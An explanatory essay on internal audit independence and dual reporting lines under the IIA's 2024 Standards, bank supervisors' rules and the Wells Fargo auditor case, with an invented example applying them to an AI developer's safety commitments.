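# Internal audit independence and dual reporting lines under the IIA's 2024 Standards, and how they would apply to AI developers

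## What internal audit is and whom it answers to

Internal audit is the function within an organisation that checks whether its controls work. A control is any step people take to limit a risk, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, locking the server room, or making a product pass a test before release. Internal auditors report their findings to the board and senior management. The person who leads them is called the chief audit executive, whatever their actual job title.

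A weakness of this arrangement is that internal auditors judge the work of managers in the same organisation that pays their salaries. An auditor who criticises an executive in a report may later need that executive to approve a new hire. The usual remedy is to have the chief audit executive report to the board, which gives internal audit its authority, and to management for day-to-day administration. People disagree about how well this works.

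### What internal auditors do

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) divide internal audit work into assurance and advice. Assurance matters more here. Suppose auditors examine how a company handles departing employees. They first settle the criteria, such as a rule that the IT department closes every account within a day of someone leaving. Then they compare the list of leavers with the account records. If forty accounts stayed open for a month, auditors call that gap between the criteria and the actual condition a finding. They rate how much the finding matters, draw a conclusion about the whole activity, and send a final report that names the people who must fix the problem and gives a deadline. Later they check that the problem was fixed.

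Internal auditors do not close the accounts themselves. If managers decline to act, and the chief audit executive thinks the remaining risk is more than the organisation has agreed to bear, she raises the matter with senior management and then with the board, which makes the decision.

External auditors, such as the accounting firms KPMG and EY, examine whether a company has prepared its financial statements according to a recognised accounting standard, and investors and regulators rely on their conclusions. Internal auditors may examine anything within the scope the board has approved, from payroll to cybersecurity, and they write mainly for people inside the company. An organisation can hire an outside firm to do its internal auditing, and the Standards then apply to that firm.

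The phrase "internal audit" is ambiguous in writing about AI, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two uses. In the loose sense, an audit is internal whenever a company's own staff carry it out, so engineers who test their employer's model for dangerous abilities would count as internal auditors. In corporate governance, the phrase means a specific function that is organisationally separate from senior management and has a direct line to the board. The engineers would not count in this sense because they lack that separation and direct line.

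### The three lines

The IIA's standard description of internal audit's place in an organisation is the Three Lines Model. The IIA adopted it in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and revised it in 2020, according to *Corporate Governance*, an article from CPA Québec, the province's accounting body. In the current version, the first line consists of the people who deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the related risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line. External auditors and other outside assurance providers are outside the three lines.

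At an AI developer, the teams that train and ship models are the first line. A safety team that runs evaluations and objects to a launch does second-line work, and so do compliance staff who track the company's legal duties. The lines describe roles, and one team can hold more than one. For example, researchers who build a safeguard and also judge whether it is good enough hold both first- and second-line roles.

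Safety teams and internal audit teams can both give product managers unwelcome advice, but a safety team's challenge feeds into management's own decisions. For that reason, the IIA treats the second line as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever the reporting lines. This applies even when a chief risk officer has a direct line to the board, an arrangement that the IIA accepts and the law requires at some financial institutions.

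According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far it can trust that account. The account might be unreliable because, for instance, the method of measuring risk is flawed. So a safety team might report that a model passed its evaluations, and internal auditors would report whether the team ran the evaluations the company had promised, on the right version of the model and at the right time. The benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice, which Schuett considers a real limit.

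### Independence and objectivity

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work in an unbiased manner. Independence describes the function's position in the organization, whereas objectivity is the individual auditor's unbiased mental attitude. An impairment is a circumstance that weakens either of them, or appears to.

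Independence is a property of the internal audit function and objectivity is a property of the individual auditor, so one can be present without the other. Suppose a hospital group's auditors are reviewing its purchasing department. The function is independent because the chief audit executive reports to the board and nobody restricts the auditors' access or changes their draft. But the auditor on the job, who rates the department's approval process as excellent, designed that process and ran purchasing until eight months ago. The Standards presume that her objectivity is impaired, because she is giving assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. In a second case, the auditor has no history with purchasing and no stake in the result, but the head of audit answers only to the finance director, who also runs purchasing. The auditor is objective and reports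 that managers have been splitting orders to stay under the approval limit, but the function is not independent, and the finance director deletes that paragraph from the draft.

The Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the profession's body for the UK and Ireland, describes each condition as inadequate without the other. Independence is easier for a board to act on, because directors can write a reporting line into a document and check that people follow it, whereas objectivity is an attitude they cannot inspect. This is one reason why arguments about internal audit so often focus on organisational structure.

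### Two reporting lines and the decisions that go with them

Functional reporting is the chief audit executive's accountability to the board for internal audit's mandate, plan, resources, results and leadership. In the Standards, "board" means the highest-level body charged with governance, which may be a board of directors, a group of trustees or an audit committee. An audit committee is the board committee that oversees financial reporting, the external auditor and usually internal audit. Administrative reporting is the chief audit executive's line to a manager, ideally the chief executive, for everyday matters. Dual reporting combines the two. The IIA assigns the decisions involved as follows.

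| Decision | Line | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, the document that records internal audit's mandate, position and reporting lines | Functional | The board approves it; senior management says what it expects of internal audit |
| Audit plan | Functional | The chief audit executive draws it up and the board approves it |
| Budget and staffing | Functional, with administrative processing | The board approves the budget and resource plan; management handles the routine paperwork |
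| Hiring the chief audit executive | Functional | The board authorises the appointment; senior management gives its views and runs the personnel process |
| Dismissing the chief audit executive | Functional | The board authorises the removal; senior management gives its views |
| Pay and performance review | Administrative, with a voice for the board | Senior management asks for the board's input and runs the process |
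| Expenses | Administrative | A manager approves them, through a process that the charter should describe |

Oddly, a board that follows the Standards can stop an executive from firing the chief audit executive but can only give input on her pay.

The profession does not consider a reporting line to management enough by itself. The IIA's *About the profession frequently asked questions* acknowledges that internal auditors plainly depend on management for their employment. The Standards illustrate the problem with a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury department, which also reports to the chief financial officer. Non-executive directors, meanwhile, work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives, who, as Schuett observes, may tell them what they want to hear. Internal audit is supposed to give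 directors a separate source of information, but it can't do that if its reports reach them only through the executives.

Reporting only to the board causes practical problems. Directors may meet once a quarter, and someone has to approve the auditors' leave and fix their system access between meetings. More importantly, the IIA argues that an administrative line into senior management gives the chief audit executive access to executives and the authority to challenge them, which is why it prefers that this line run to the chief executive rather than a more junior officer. Auditors also need to hear about reorganisations and new products while these are still being planned, or their audit plans will be out of date. Reporting to the board makes auditors independent of management only to the extent that the board itself is. The Chartered IIA recommends reporting to an independent board member,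 but acknowledges that true independence is harder to arrange in bodies, such as local councils, whose boards have no independent members.

Internal audit's reporting lines have varied by region. In a 2012 IIA survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 74% of chief audit executives in North America reported functionally to the audit committee, compared with 65% in Europe and 36% in Latin America.

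### The IIA and the force of its Standards

The IIA, founded in 1941, is an international professional association with more than 260,000 members (IIA, 2025). Its Standards are professional rules that bind its members, as the Chartered IIA's *What standards must our members follow?* explains, but they bind a company's board only if a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them. IIA-Australia acknowledges that compliance is not mandatory in every Australian jurisdiction, and the IIA's *Global Public Policy Position Paper* urges governments to adopt the Standards. The Standards impose duties on auditors, but list what boards and senior managers ought to supply as "essential conditions". A chief audit executive cannot compel the board or senior managers to meet these conditions. If the board refuses one, she has to explain the possible consequences and can propose an alternative. If she still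 disagrees, she can record the board's reasons and make the record available to an outside quality assessor.

The current Standards replaced the 2017 version. The IIA's *Why were the Standards updated?* (2024) dates the start of the revision to 2021, and the IIA (2024) counted nearly 19,000 comments in the consultation. The new Standards were published on 9 January 2024 and took effect a year later, incorporating the Code of Ethics and several other previously separate documents. According to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), "should" meant in 2017 that the IIA expected conformance unless circumstances justified a departure, whereas in 2024 it marks a practice that the IIA prefers but does not require. The administrative reporting line to the chief executive is one of these preferences, so a company can put the line elsewhere, with safeguards, and still conform.

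### A finding that the chief executive wants softened

An invented case helps show how the arrangements differ. An AI developer has a safety framework, a set of written commitments about dangerous capabilities. One commitment is that staff will not use a new model internally until the safety team finishes testing whether it can help with cyberattacks. The internal auditors compare access logs with the date on the test report and find that 140 engineers used the new model for nine days before testing was finished. The safety team found nothing alarming in the completed tests. The chief audit executive drafts a finding that the company broke its own framework, and rates it high.

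The chief executive reads the draft and asks the head of internal audit to call the finding a documentation delay and rate it low. His reasons are that no harm followed, the framework never defines "use", and he expects the directors to overreact three weeks before a launch. He also approves her expenses and decides her bonus. The board has an audit committee, to which she reports functionally, and a safety committee, which oversees the company's safety and security risks.

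Part of what he wants is fair. If the framework is ambiguous, her report should say so, and the IIA expects a chief audit executive to discuss a disagreement with senior management first, so that the board receives accurate facts along with management's view of them. But relabelling the breach would conflict with the Standards, which forbid internal auditors to conceal or omit findings. Pressure from management to suppress or change a finding may itself impair independence. The final report needs her approval, not his. If the dispute threatens her ability to do her job, she must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to step in. The Standards support her in this dispute, but he still decides her bonus.

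There are four main views on how to secure the independence of the head of internal audit. The IIA says the board should give her authority and control her appointment and removal, while the chief executive handles administration. Bank supervisors require banks to keep internal audit independent and send their own examiners to check that it is. The law on US inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, adds a reporting line outside the organisation, to Congress. Sceptics argue that executives keep their power over careers, budgets and information under any of these arrangements, so changing the reporting lines makes little difference.

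## The profession's answer: authority from the board, administration by management

Internal auditors may have to examine any manager, including the chief executive. A manager who controlled internal audit could decide whether anyone examined his own work. The IIA wants the auditors' authority to come from the board because it is the only body inside the organisation with power over the chief executive. If a research director refuses to hand over test records, the auditor can reply that the board has already approved her access to them.

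The IIA supports the administrative line partly because it gives the chief audit executive some standing among managers, which the board can't do. Managers have to fix what the auditors find, and they are more likely to do so if she has that standing. Dividing decisions between the board and management also limits what a hostile manager can do. A chief executive who is angry about a report can query her travel claim, but he needs the directors' agreement to cancel next year's audits or dismiss her. He also has to assume that the directors will hear about any pressure, because she meets them regularly.

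Another advantage is that a board can set all this up by a vote, without waiting for a law or a regulator. But it works only if the directors use their powers, and the IIA cannot make them do so. This limit explains much of the wording of Domain III, the part of the Standards that deals with the board, senior management and the chief audit executive.

### Requirements, essential conditions and considerations

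Domain III contains Principles 6, 7 and 8 of the Standards' fifteen principles. Under these principles the board authorises internal audit, gives it an independent position and oversees it. Each principle has several standards, each with requirements, essential conditions and considerations for implementation.

Standard 8.2, on resources, requires the chief audit executive to evaluate whether she has enough resources to carry out her plan and to tell the board about the effects of any shortage. One of the standard's essential conditions is that the board discusses the matter with her at least once a year. Its considerations recommend quarterly discussions, which the IIA calls a leading practice.

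A chief audit executive who skips the evaluation breaks a rule of her profession. If the board never holds the yearly discussion, an essential condition is missing, and internal audit may be out of conformance, but only after she has tried to find a solution with the board. The board breaks no rule by holding the discussion once a year instead of four times.

The force of the essential conditions is easy to overstate. Swale Borough Council in England told its audit committee in a briefing that the committee must now conform with the "Essential Requirements" in Domain III. The Standards contain no such category, and the requirements in that domain apply to the chief audit executive.

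### Principle 6: mandate, charter and access

Internal audit's mandate is its authority, role and responsibilities. The charter must state this mandate, the function's purpose and its commitment to the Standards. Under Standards 6.1 and 6.2, the chief audit executive must give the board and senior management the information they need to establish the mandate, and must write the charter and discuss it with them. The board's approval of the charter is an essential condition under the Standards.

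The scope of internal audit is probably the most important thing the board settles in the charter. The IIA accepts that it may cover the whole organisation or only a part of it. Suppose the board of an AI developer approves a charter that covers finance, payroll and office IT. The auditors then have no right to see the research division's evaluation logs, and a refusal to share them does not impair the auditors' independence. If the charter also covers the research division, the same refusal may impair their independence, because managers are restricting access that the auditors need for work the board has approved. An executive who wants to keep auditors away from a subject therefore has good reason to argue for a narrow charter before anyone proposes an audit.

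For this reason the chief audit executive must periodically assess whether circumstances have changed enough to reopen the mandate, and the IIA recommends doing so at least annually. Its examples of such changes include an acquisition, a new strategy and a new law. The IIA also recommends that the charter describe how management will process budgets, approve the chief audit executive's expenses and review her performance. A charter without these details can still conform to the Standards, but it leaves the limits of management's administrative role unwritten.

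Standard 6.3 covers the board's practical support for internal audit. Under its essential conditions, the board approves the audit plan and budget and works with senior management to give auditors unrestricted access to records, staff and premises. The board also asks both senior management and the auditors whether anyone is limiting the auditors' scope, authority or resources.

The Standards protect the plan slightly more firmly than the budget. According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), they require the board to approve the plan and any significant change to it. For the budget, the requirement is only that the chief audit executive "must seek" the board's approval. Commenters on the draft had opposed requiring board approval of the budget, and the IIA chose the weaker wording because chief audit executives do not control which body approves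 their budgets.

Another essential condition in Standard 6.3 is that the board periodically meets the chief audit executive without senior management present. The IIA recommends at least one such session a year and describes quarterly sessions as a leading practice, often held straight after an ordinary board meeting. If the chief audit executive has to ask for a private meeting, the chief executive can guess that she has a complaint, which he can't infer from a regularly scheduled session. The IIA still advises her to tell senior management about these discussions unless that would be inappropriate, for example if they concerned an executive's misconduct.

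### Principle 7: reporting, appointment and removal

Standard 7.1 deals with organisational independence. Its essential conditions include a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board and is senior enough to work without interference from management. The board must also have power over her appointment and removal, and a lesser say in her pay.

The words "functionally" and "administratively" appear in Standard 7.1 only in the considerations. The essential conditions refer to a direct reporting relationship with the board and do not mention an administrative line. In the considerations, the IIA notes that the administrative line "is often to a member of management" and calls it leading practice for that manager to be the chief executive. Dual reporting, commonly described as the profession's rule, therefore combines an essential condition with advice. A critic who finds that a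 company's head of audit reports administratively to the general counsel would still have to ask what safeguards the company uses and who audits the legal department.

The IIA's example of an auditor who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury department shows why that second question matters. The final text limits the example to a "non-CEO" senior executive, a restriction missing from the 2023 draft. Some such exception was necessary because a chief executive is ultimately responsible for everything in the company, so the reporting line to the chief executive that the IIA recommends would otherwise have impaired every audit. But the example now doesn't cover an auditor who examines the chief executive's own decisions while he approves her expenses and runs her pay review. She would have to rely on the general definition of an impairment.

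Most of the protections in Standard 7.1 depend on the board. The chief audit executive's main duty under the standard is to confirm to the board, at least once a year, that internal audit is independent. She must also disclose any incident that may have impaired its independence and any action taken in response. An executive who pressures her therefore knows that she has to report it within the year. To keep quiet, she would have to leave the incident out of a formal statement to the board, which is harder than simply not mentioning it. The weakness is that the board hears only her account, and she may want to stay on good terms with the executive.

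Under the same standard, if the governing structure does not support independence, the chief audit executive must document the features that limit it and any safeguards. She must also document safeguards in the charter if she takes on continuing work outside auditing, such as running compliance.

### Principle 8: disputes and resources

Under Standard 8.1, the chief audit executive must report her plan, her budget, any significant changes to them, and her results to both the board and senior management. The same standard requires her to give the board the facts of a dispute with senior management that threatens her work. Under the matching essential condition, the board discusses the dispute with her and supports her where necessary.

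She has to judge whether a dispute is serious enough to report, and under pressure she might decide that it isn't. The board can make this easier by agreeing criteria with her in advance, which is another of the essential conditions. For instance, it could ask to see every finding that she rated high and management wanted to rate lower. She would then be following a standing instruction when she reported the chief executive's objection, so he could hardly accuse her of going behind his back.

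A different rule applies when managers accept the finding but do nothing about it, for instance because they decide that a better process for closing former employees' accounts would cost too much. The disagreement is then about how much risk the organisation should bear. Standard 11.5, in Domain IV on managing internal audit, requires the chief audit executive to take an excessive risk to senior management, and then to the board, but she is not responsible for resolving it. The board may decide to accept the risk from the open accounts without compromising internal audit's independence.

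### What changed between 2017 and 2024

The 2017 Standards stated the principle more bluntly. Under Standard 1100, internal audit "must be independent", and under Standard 1110 the chief audit executive "must report to a level within the organization" that allows internal audit to fulfil its responsibilities. Standard 1111 required her to communicate and interact directly with the board. According to the text accompanying Standard 1100, a "dual-reporting relationship" could give her the access she needs.

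These duties fell on the wrong people, because a chief audit executive does not choose her own boss and auditors cannot make themselves independent of the managers who employ them. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards Public Comment Draft* (2023) tried to correct this by giving duties directly to boards. Each standard in Domain III had a heading for the board's responsibilities, with sentences that began "The board must". The board had to approve the mandate, ensure unrestricted access and ensure freedom from interference. It even had to ensure that internal audit conformed with the Standards. A leaflet the IIA produced during the consultation described Domain III as listing "the requirements for the board".

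The consultation ran from 1 March to 30 May 2023, and Accounting Today's *IIA approves revised global internal audit standards* reports 1,600 completed surveys. Many commenters on Domain III opposed the duties on boards, and some argued that neither internal audit nor its head can control what a board does. Still, most people who answered the questions about Principles 6 and 8 agreed with them. For Principle 6, 53% of 205 people agreed and 34% disagreed, the highest level of disagreement for any of the fifteen principles. For Principle 8, 57% of 143 people agreed and 29% disagreed. People with objections may have been more likely to answer these questions, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in the profession.

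Not all directors resisted. The Institute of Directors in New Zealand told the IIA that boards have a responsibility to approve the internal audit mandate. But the objection about control had some merit, because the IIA could do nothing to a board that ignored a "must", and the auditors could then no longer claim to follow the Standards.

In the final version, the IIA turned the requirements for boards into essential conditions, added conditions for senior management, and addressed the remaining requirements to the chief audit executive, who also took over responsibility for conformance. The board's remaining responsibility is to support and oversee internal audit. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive’s Guide to Domain III* calls the relationship between the board, senior management and the chief audit executive a "three-way partnership".

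| Protection | 2017 Standards | 2023 draft | 2024 Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal of the chief audit executive | Board approves (an example of functional reporting) | Board must "approve and/or participate in" the decisions | Board authorises (essential condition) |
| Her pay | Board approves (an example of functional reporting) | Board must "approve and/or participate in" the decisions | Board gives input to senior management (essential condition) |
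| Budget | Board approves (an example of functional reporting) | Board approves, as part of its duty to support internal audit | Board approves (essential condition); chief audit executive must seek approval |
| Access to records and staff | Charter authorises it | Board must ensure it | Board works with senior management to enable it (essential condition) |
| Freedom from interference | Internal audit must have it | Board must ensure it | Board engages with senior management to ensure it (essential condition) |

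The board's role in setting the chief audit executive's pay shrank from approval to input. The size of the change depends on how one reads the 2017 text. An interpretation attached to Standard 1110 listed approval of pay as an example of functional reporting. The IIA's *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* counted interpretations as part of the mandatory text, so the example was more than a suggestion. But because it was only an example, a board that left pay to the chief executive had not necessarily broken a rule. The 2023 draft had already loosened the position, since a board could satisfy "approve and/or participate in" by taking part in a discussion.

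The same phrase in the draft covered appointment and removal, so the final text is firmer than the draft on hiring and firing but weaker on pay. A board may still approve the chief audit executive's pay, but she can no longer cite the Standards when she asks it to. This matters because cutting her bonus is easier than dismissing her and attracts less attention.

The shift from duties to conditions probably matters less than it appears. Under the draft, a board that refused to do its part would have left internal audit out of conformance, and the IIA could not have penalized the directors. The same can happen under the final text. The main difference is that the board and the chief audit executive may now agree on a substitute for a condition.

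### When a board refuses a condition

Suppose a board does not want to meet privately with the chief audit executive because its chair, who is also the chief executive, regards such meetings as a sign of distrust. The chief audit executive must first explain, with examples, how the absence of private meetings could affect internal audit's work or its conformance with particular standards. She might point out that the directors would have no comfortable way to hear about an audit of the chief executive's spending. She should also discuss alternatives that could achieve the same result, such as a monthly call with an independent director who leads the audit committee.

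If she and the board agree that the call is good enough, internal audit can still conform with the Standards, but she must document why they consider the private sessions unnecessary and what replaces them.

If they don't agree, she may conclude that internal audit cannot conform. She should then document the board's reasons, share the document with the board and senior management, and make it available to the outside assessor who reviews internal audit at least once every five years. The IIA uses "must" for recording an agreement but only "should" for recording a refusal, and it leaves the conclusion to her with "may". This gives a chief audit executive some room to avoid a confrontation, even though a refusal is when later readers most need a record.

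A conclusion of non-conformance has modest consequences. The chief audit executive reports on conformance to the board every year, so the directors will see their refusal described in writing. She also has to disclose relevant non-conformance in audit reports, and a regulator or business partner who asks whether the company follows the Standards will learn that it does not fully follow them. A board that doesn't mind this can keep refusing. The procedure is more useful with directors who refused casually or on an executive's advice, since they now have to give reasons.

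### A budget cut after an unwelcome audit

In the earlier example, auditors at an AI developer found that 140 engineers had used a new model before the safety team finished testing it. Suppose the chief audit executive keeps the high rating she gave the finding, and it reaches the board. Two months later, the chief financial officer proposes to cut internal audit from ten auditors to seven, and explains that every support department has to save money.

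She suspects retaliation but doesn't need to prove it. The IIA's example of an impairment is a budget too small for internal audit to fulfil the responsibilities in its charter, whatever the motive for the cut. This helps her because motives are hard to establish and the chief financial officer may be telling the truth. However, a retaliatory cut can fall outside the example if internal audit can still fulfil those responsibilities.

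Her first task under Standard 8.2 is to work out what the cut would do. Each auditor has about 1,200 hours a year for audits, so ten auditors have 12,000. The board approved a plan of 24 audits at about 500 hours each, which uses all of those hours. Seven auditors would have 8,400 hours, enough for 16 audits. She lists the eight audits she would have to drop, including a follow-up on access to untested models and a review of how the company protects its model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

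She must tell the board about these effects and how she proposes to deal with the shortage. She must also seek its approval for the new budget and for dropping eight audits, because that is a significant change to the plan. The chief financial officer can propose the cut, but he can't present it to her as settled. At the next private session, she can mention that the proposal arrived two months after the finding and leave the directors to interpret the timing.

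The directors might reject the cut, or they might accept it, approve a plan with 16 audits and record that they understand what the company will no longer check. The Standards allow this second outcome, even if it is unwise, as long as the remaining budget still covers the responsibilities in the charter. Internal audit's independence is supposed to protect it from management, and here the board made the decision knowing the facts. If seven auditors can't do what the charter requires, the board has to find more money, narrow the charter or accept that internal audit's independence may be impaired.

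Third, the directors might decline to vote because they regard departmental budgets as the chief executive's business. They would then be refusing an essential condition, and the chief audit executive would start the procedure for disagreements. She could propose that the chief executive set the budget above a minimum fixed by the board, with any cut below that minimum returning to the directors. If they accepted, she would document the arrangement and could still claim conformance. If they refused, she could conclude that internal audit does not conform.

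Management can also reduce internal audit's staff without changing its budget. If the board approves ten posts, three auditors leave, and the chief executive then freezes hiring, the approved budget stays in place. The freeze doesn't overrule the board either, because personnel administration belongs to management. But the chief audit executive's duty under Standard 8.2 concerns the resources she has, so she must tell the board that she has seven auditors for a plan that needs ten, and ask it to exempt internal audit from the freeze.

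## The bank supervisors' answer: independence set by rule and examined from outside

A board that refuses one of the IIA's essential conditions risks little more than a written record of its refusal. Bank supervisors think this leaves too much to boards. They accept the IIA's basic design but put the main protections into rules or official guidance and send examiners to check whether banks follow them.

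One reason is that a bank's directors answer to shareholders, but its failure can also cause losses for depositors and the fund that insures deposits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes account of this when it decides whether a practice is "unsafe or unsound". According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), a ruling against two former auditors at Wells Fargo, the test covers abnormal risk to the bank, its shareholders or "the agencies administering the insurance funds". The IIA lets a board accept an excessive risk, which is easier to defend when the people who would bear the loss elected the board.

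Supervisors also depend on internal auditors. Examiners can look at only a fraction of what a large bank does, so they want to know whether they can trust the bank's own checks. At the Wells Fargo hearing, OCC examiner Gregory Coleman called internal audit the "third and really last line of defense" that his agency looks to.

### What the banking texts add

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for national authorities to apply. After the 2008 financial crisis, it replaced its 2001 guidance on internal audit with 20 principles, which it announced in *The internal audit function in banks, final document issued* (2012). The Committee also encourages auditors to follow the IIA's standards, according to the consolidated guidelines of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee.

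The Committee's two most important additions are a rule on audit scope and a set of duties for supervisors. Every activity and entity of a bank must fall within internal audit's scope, so a bank executive can't use a narrow charter to keep auditors out of a division, as one could under the IIA's Standards. Under the last five principles, supervisors should talk regularly with a bank's internal auditors, assess whether the auditors have enough standing and authority, report any weakness to the board, and be ready to make the bank fix it by a deadline.

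The Committee's 2015 corporate governance principles, which Better Regulation's *Principle 10* reproduces in part, make internal audit accountable to the board and independent of the activities it audits. Under these principles, a bank that removes its chief audit executive should also disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The IIA's Standards do not require a board to explain such a removal to anyone outside the organization.

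The Basel Committee still lists its internal audit guidance (2012) as current. The version of its core principles for supervision in force since April 2024 refers to that guidance and requires supervisors to determine that banks have adequate internal controls (Better Regulation, *Principle 26*, 2024).

In the United States, the Federal Reserve issued supervisory letter SR 13-1 in January 2013 to supplement a 2003 statement on internal audit by several banking agencies. It covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve thinks auditors are most objective when the chief audit executive reports administratively to the chief executive. If a bank chooses a different administrative reporting line, its audit committee should document why and check at least once a year that the arrangement has not made the chief audit executive less impartial. The IIA prefers the same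 reporting line but leaves more of the follow-up to the chief audit executive. FM magazine's *Internal audit reporting line to chief executive gains steam* (2013) reported that some in the profession expected the Federal Reserve's preference to spread to other industries. The letter remains in force. A revision of 1 October 2025 removed references to reputational risk from the Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013).

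The OCC's heightened standards of 2014 (Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations) go further on pay and rank. The chief audit executive must rank one level below the chief executive. The audit committee approves her appointment, removal and pay, including each annual adjustment. Its approval of her pay closes a gap in the IIA's Standards, which let a chief executive decide the chief audit executive's bonus even though he can't dismiss her. Either the committee or the chief executive oversees her administrative activities, and no executive who runs a business line may oversee internal audit.

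The OCC also says that internal audit should keep a complete inventory of the bank's material processes and products, assess the risks of each, and tell the audit committee the root cause of any material problem. The OCC calls these standards "guidelines", but it adopted them under a statute that lets it require a compliance plan from a bank that falls short and enforce the plan by order.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issued its current guidelines on internal governance in 2021 and consulted on a revision in 2025. Under the 2021 guidelines, a bank may not remove its head of internal audit without approval from the board in its supervisory role, and a significant bank must promptly tell its supervisor the main reasons for the removal. Audit staff's pay must not depend on the performance of the activities they audit.

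UK regulators hold named individuals responsible. A bank's head of internal audit holds a "senior management function", SMF5, and the Prudential Regulation Authority must approve her before she starts. She has a personal duty to tell regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told. A non-executive director, usually the chair of the audit committee, is personally responsible for safeguarding internal audit's independence. UK regulators can fine a director, whereas the IIA had no way to enforce the duties that its 2023 draft placed on boards. The Treasury and the regulators began consulting in July 2025 on simplifying the wider regime.

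The Internal Audit Code of Practice from the Chartered IIA, a professional body, is also strict about independence. Published in September 2024 and in effect since January 2025, it applies to companies and charities as well as banks. Under the code, the chief audit executive reports primarily to the audit committee chair, who sets her objectives and appraises her. If she has held the post for more than seven years, the committee should discuss her independence every year. But the code is voluntary, and no examiner checks whether boards follow it.

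| Requirement | IIA Standards | Bank supervisors | UK Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative line | Chief executive preferred | Federal Reserve: chief executive, or a documented reason and a yearly check. OCC: chief executive or audit committee | Chief executive, if there is such a line |
| Dismissal | Board authorises | OCC: audit committee approves. EBA: board approves, and significant banks tell the supervisor why. Basel: public disclosure and a discussion with the supervisor | Audit committee decides |
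| Pay | Board gives input | OCC: audit committee approves. EBA: no link to the results of audited activities | Audit committee chair recommends it to the remuneration committee |
| Bar on operating duties | Other duties allowed with safeguards | Basel and EBA: auditors do not design or operate the controls they audit | Separate from risk management, compliance and finance |
| Supervisor's access to the auditor | No right for supervisors | Basel: regular contact. UK: approval before appointment and a personal duty to disclose | Open and cooperative relationship with regulators |

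These provisions would change the earlier budget dispute. Under the IIA's Standards, the dispute may end if the directors accept the cut from ten auditors to seven. At a bank, an examiner can read the plan, ask the chief audit executive what she dropped, and tell the board that the remaining audits do not cover the bank's main risks. The directors can still disagree, but they have to defend the decision to someone who doesn't work for them, and the chief financial officer knows this when he proposes the cut.

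### The chief auditor of Wells Fargo

Between 2013 and 2016, David Julian, the chief auditor of Wells Fargo, had most of what these rules are meant to provide. He reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, presented regularly to directors and led a department of about 1,100 people. The department's charter covered fraud and whether pay schemes encouraged the right behaviour. Meanwhile, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales targets were opening millions of accounts that customers had not authorised.

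In January 2020 the OCC charged Julian and Paul McLinko, the executive who oversaw audits of the bank's retail branches, with recklessly unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of fiduciary duty. After a 38-day hearing before an administrative law judge, the acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, ruled against both on the first charge in January 2025 and left the second undecided.

Hsu's first finding against Julian concerned the audit plan. Julian had read newspaper reports of the misconduct in 2013, and the bank's risk committee rated sales practices among its highest risks. Yet from 2014 to 2016, no audit tested branch account openings for signs of it. The auditors had planned one that would have, but in October 2015 McLinko approved removing sales practices from it. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016.

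The second finding was that Julian failed to warn the board. In July 2015, November 2015 and February 2016, he reported to the audit committee that the branch audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices", although the last two reports came after the change. In October 2015 his department rated the management of sales practices as needing improvement, but according to the OCC, it never shared that opinion outside internal audit. He first gave the board a rating of "weak" in May 2017, after the bank had abolished its branch sales targets.

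A third finding concerned executive pay. Julian was a non-voting member of a committee that advised on whether executives should lose part of their bonuses for managing risk badly. In 2016 he did not raise with the committee three adverse assessments of sales practices, which included five formal criticisms from the OCC. The committee recommended cutting the bonus of the retail bank's chief risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, by 4%, or $9,100.

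McLinko's case shows that an auditor can lose his independence at a level that reporting rules don't usually cover. He reported to Julian, and no retail executive had authority over him. But he wanted those executives to see his team as "more of a partner", let Russ Anderson edit a draft audit report, and promised that one audit issue would not reach the board. In the IIA's terms, he mainly lost his objectivity, and a rule about where the chief auditor reports could not have prevented that.

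Both men argued that only the IIA's standards applied to them, and their experts testified that they had acted properly. Hsu rejected this. He called the IIA's rules "baseline standards" for auditors in general and judged the two men mainly by the OCC's handbook and heightened standards. The two sets of standards differ less than this suggests, because the IIA also requires a risk-based audit plan. Still, under the ruling, a bank auditor can't defend himself just by showing that he met his profession's rules.

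Julian also argued that the directors already knew about the misconduct and that repeating it would have buried more useful information. Hsu replied that the problem continued for years, so repetition was necessary. On the whole record, I think Hsu has the stronger argument, because the committee needed to know that nobody was testing the branches, and only internal audit could tell it that.

In the American Banker interview *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian said he had fully performed his duties and accused the OCC of targeting him to hide its own poor work. The OCC replied that its action was "warranted and fully supported".

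The OCC's examiners found the gap in the bank's auditing more than a year before the scandal broke in September 2016, but they did not get it closed. In May 2015 one examiner wrote in an email that the real problem was management, and that by focusing on internal audit the agency was trying to "'pin the tail' on the wrong donkey". A month later the OCC criticised the auditors' limited oversight of sales practices, and the bank promised a comprehensive approach, with McLinko among the executives responsible. Four months after that, he approved the narrower branch audit. In April 2017 the OCC acknowledged that it had failed to take timely and effective action.

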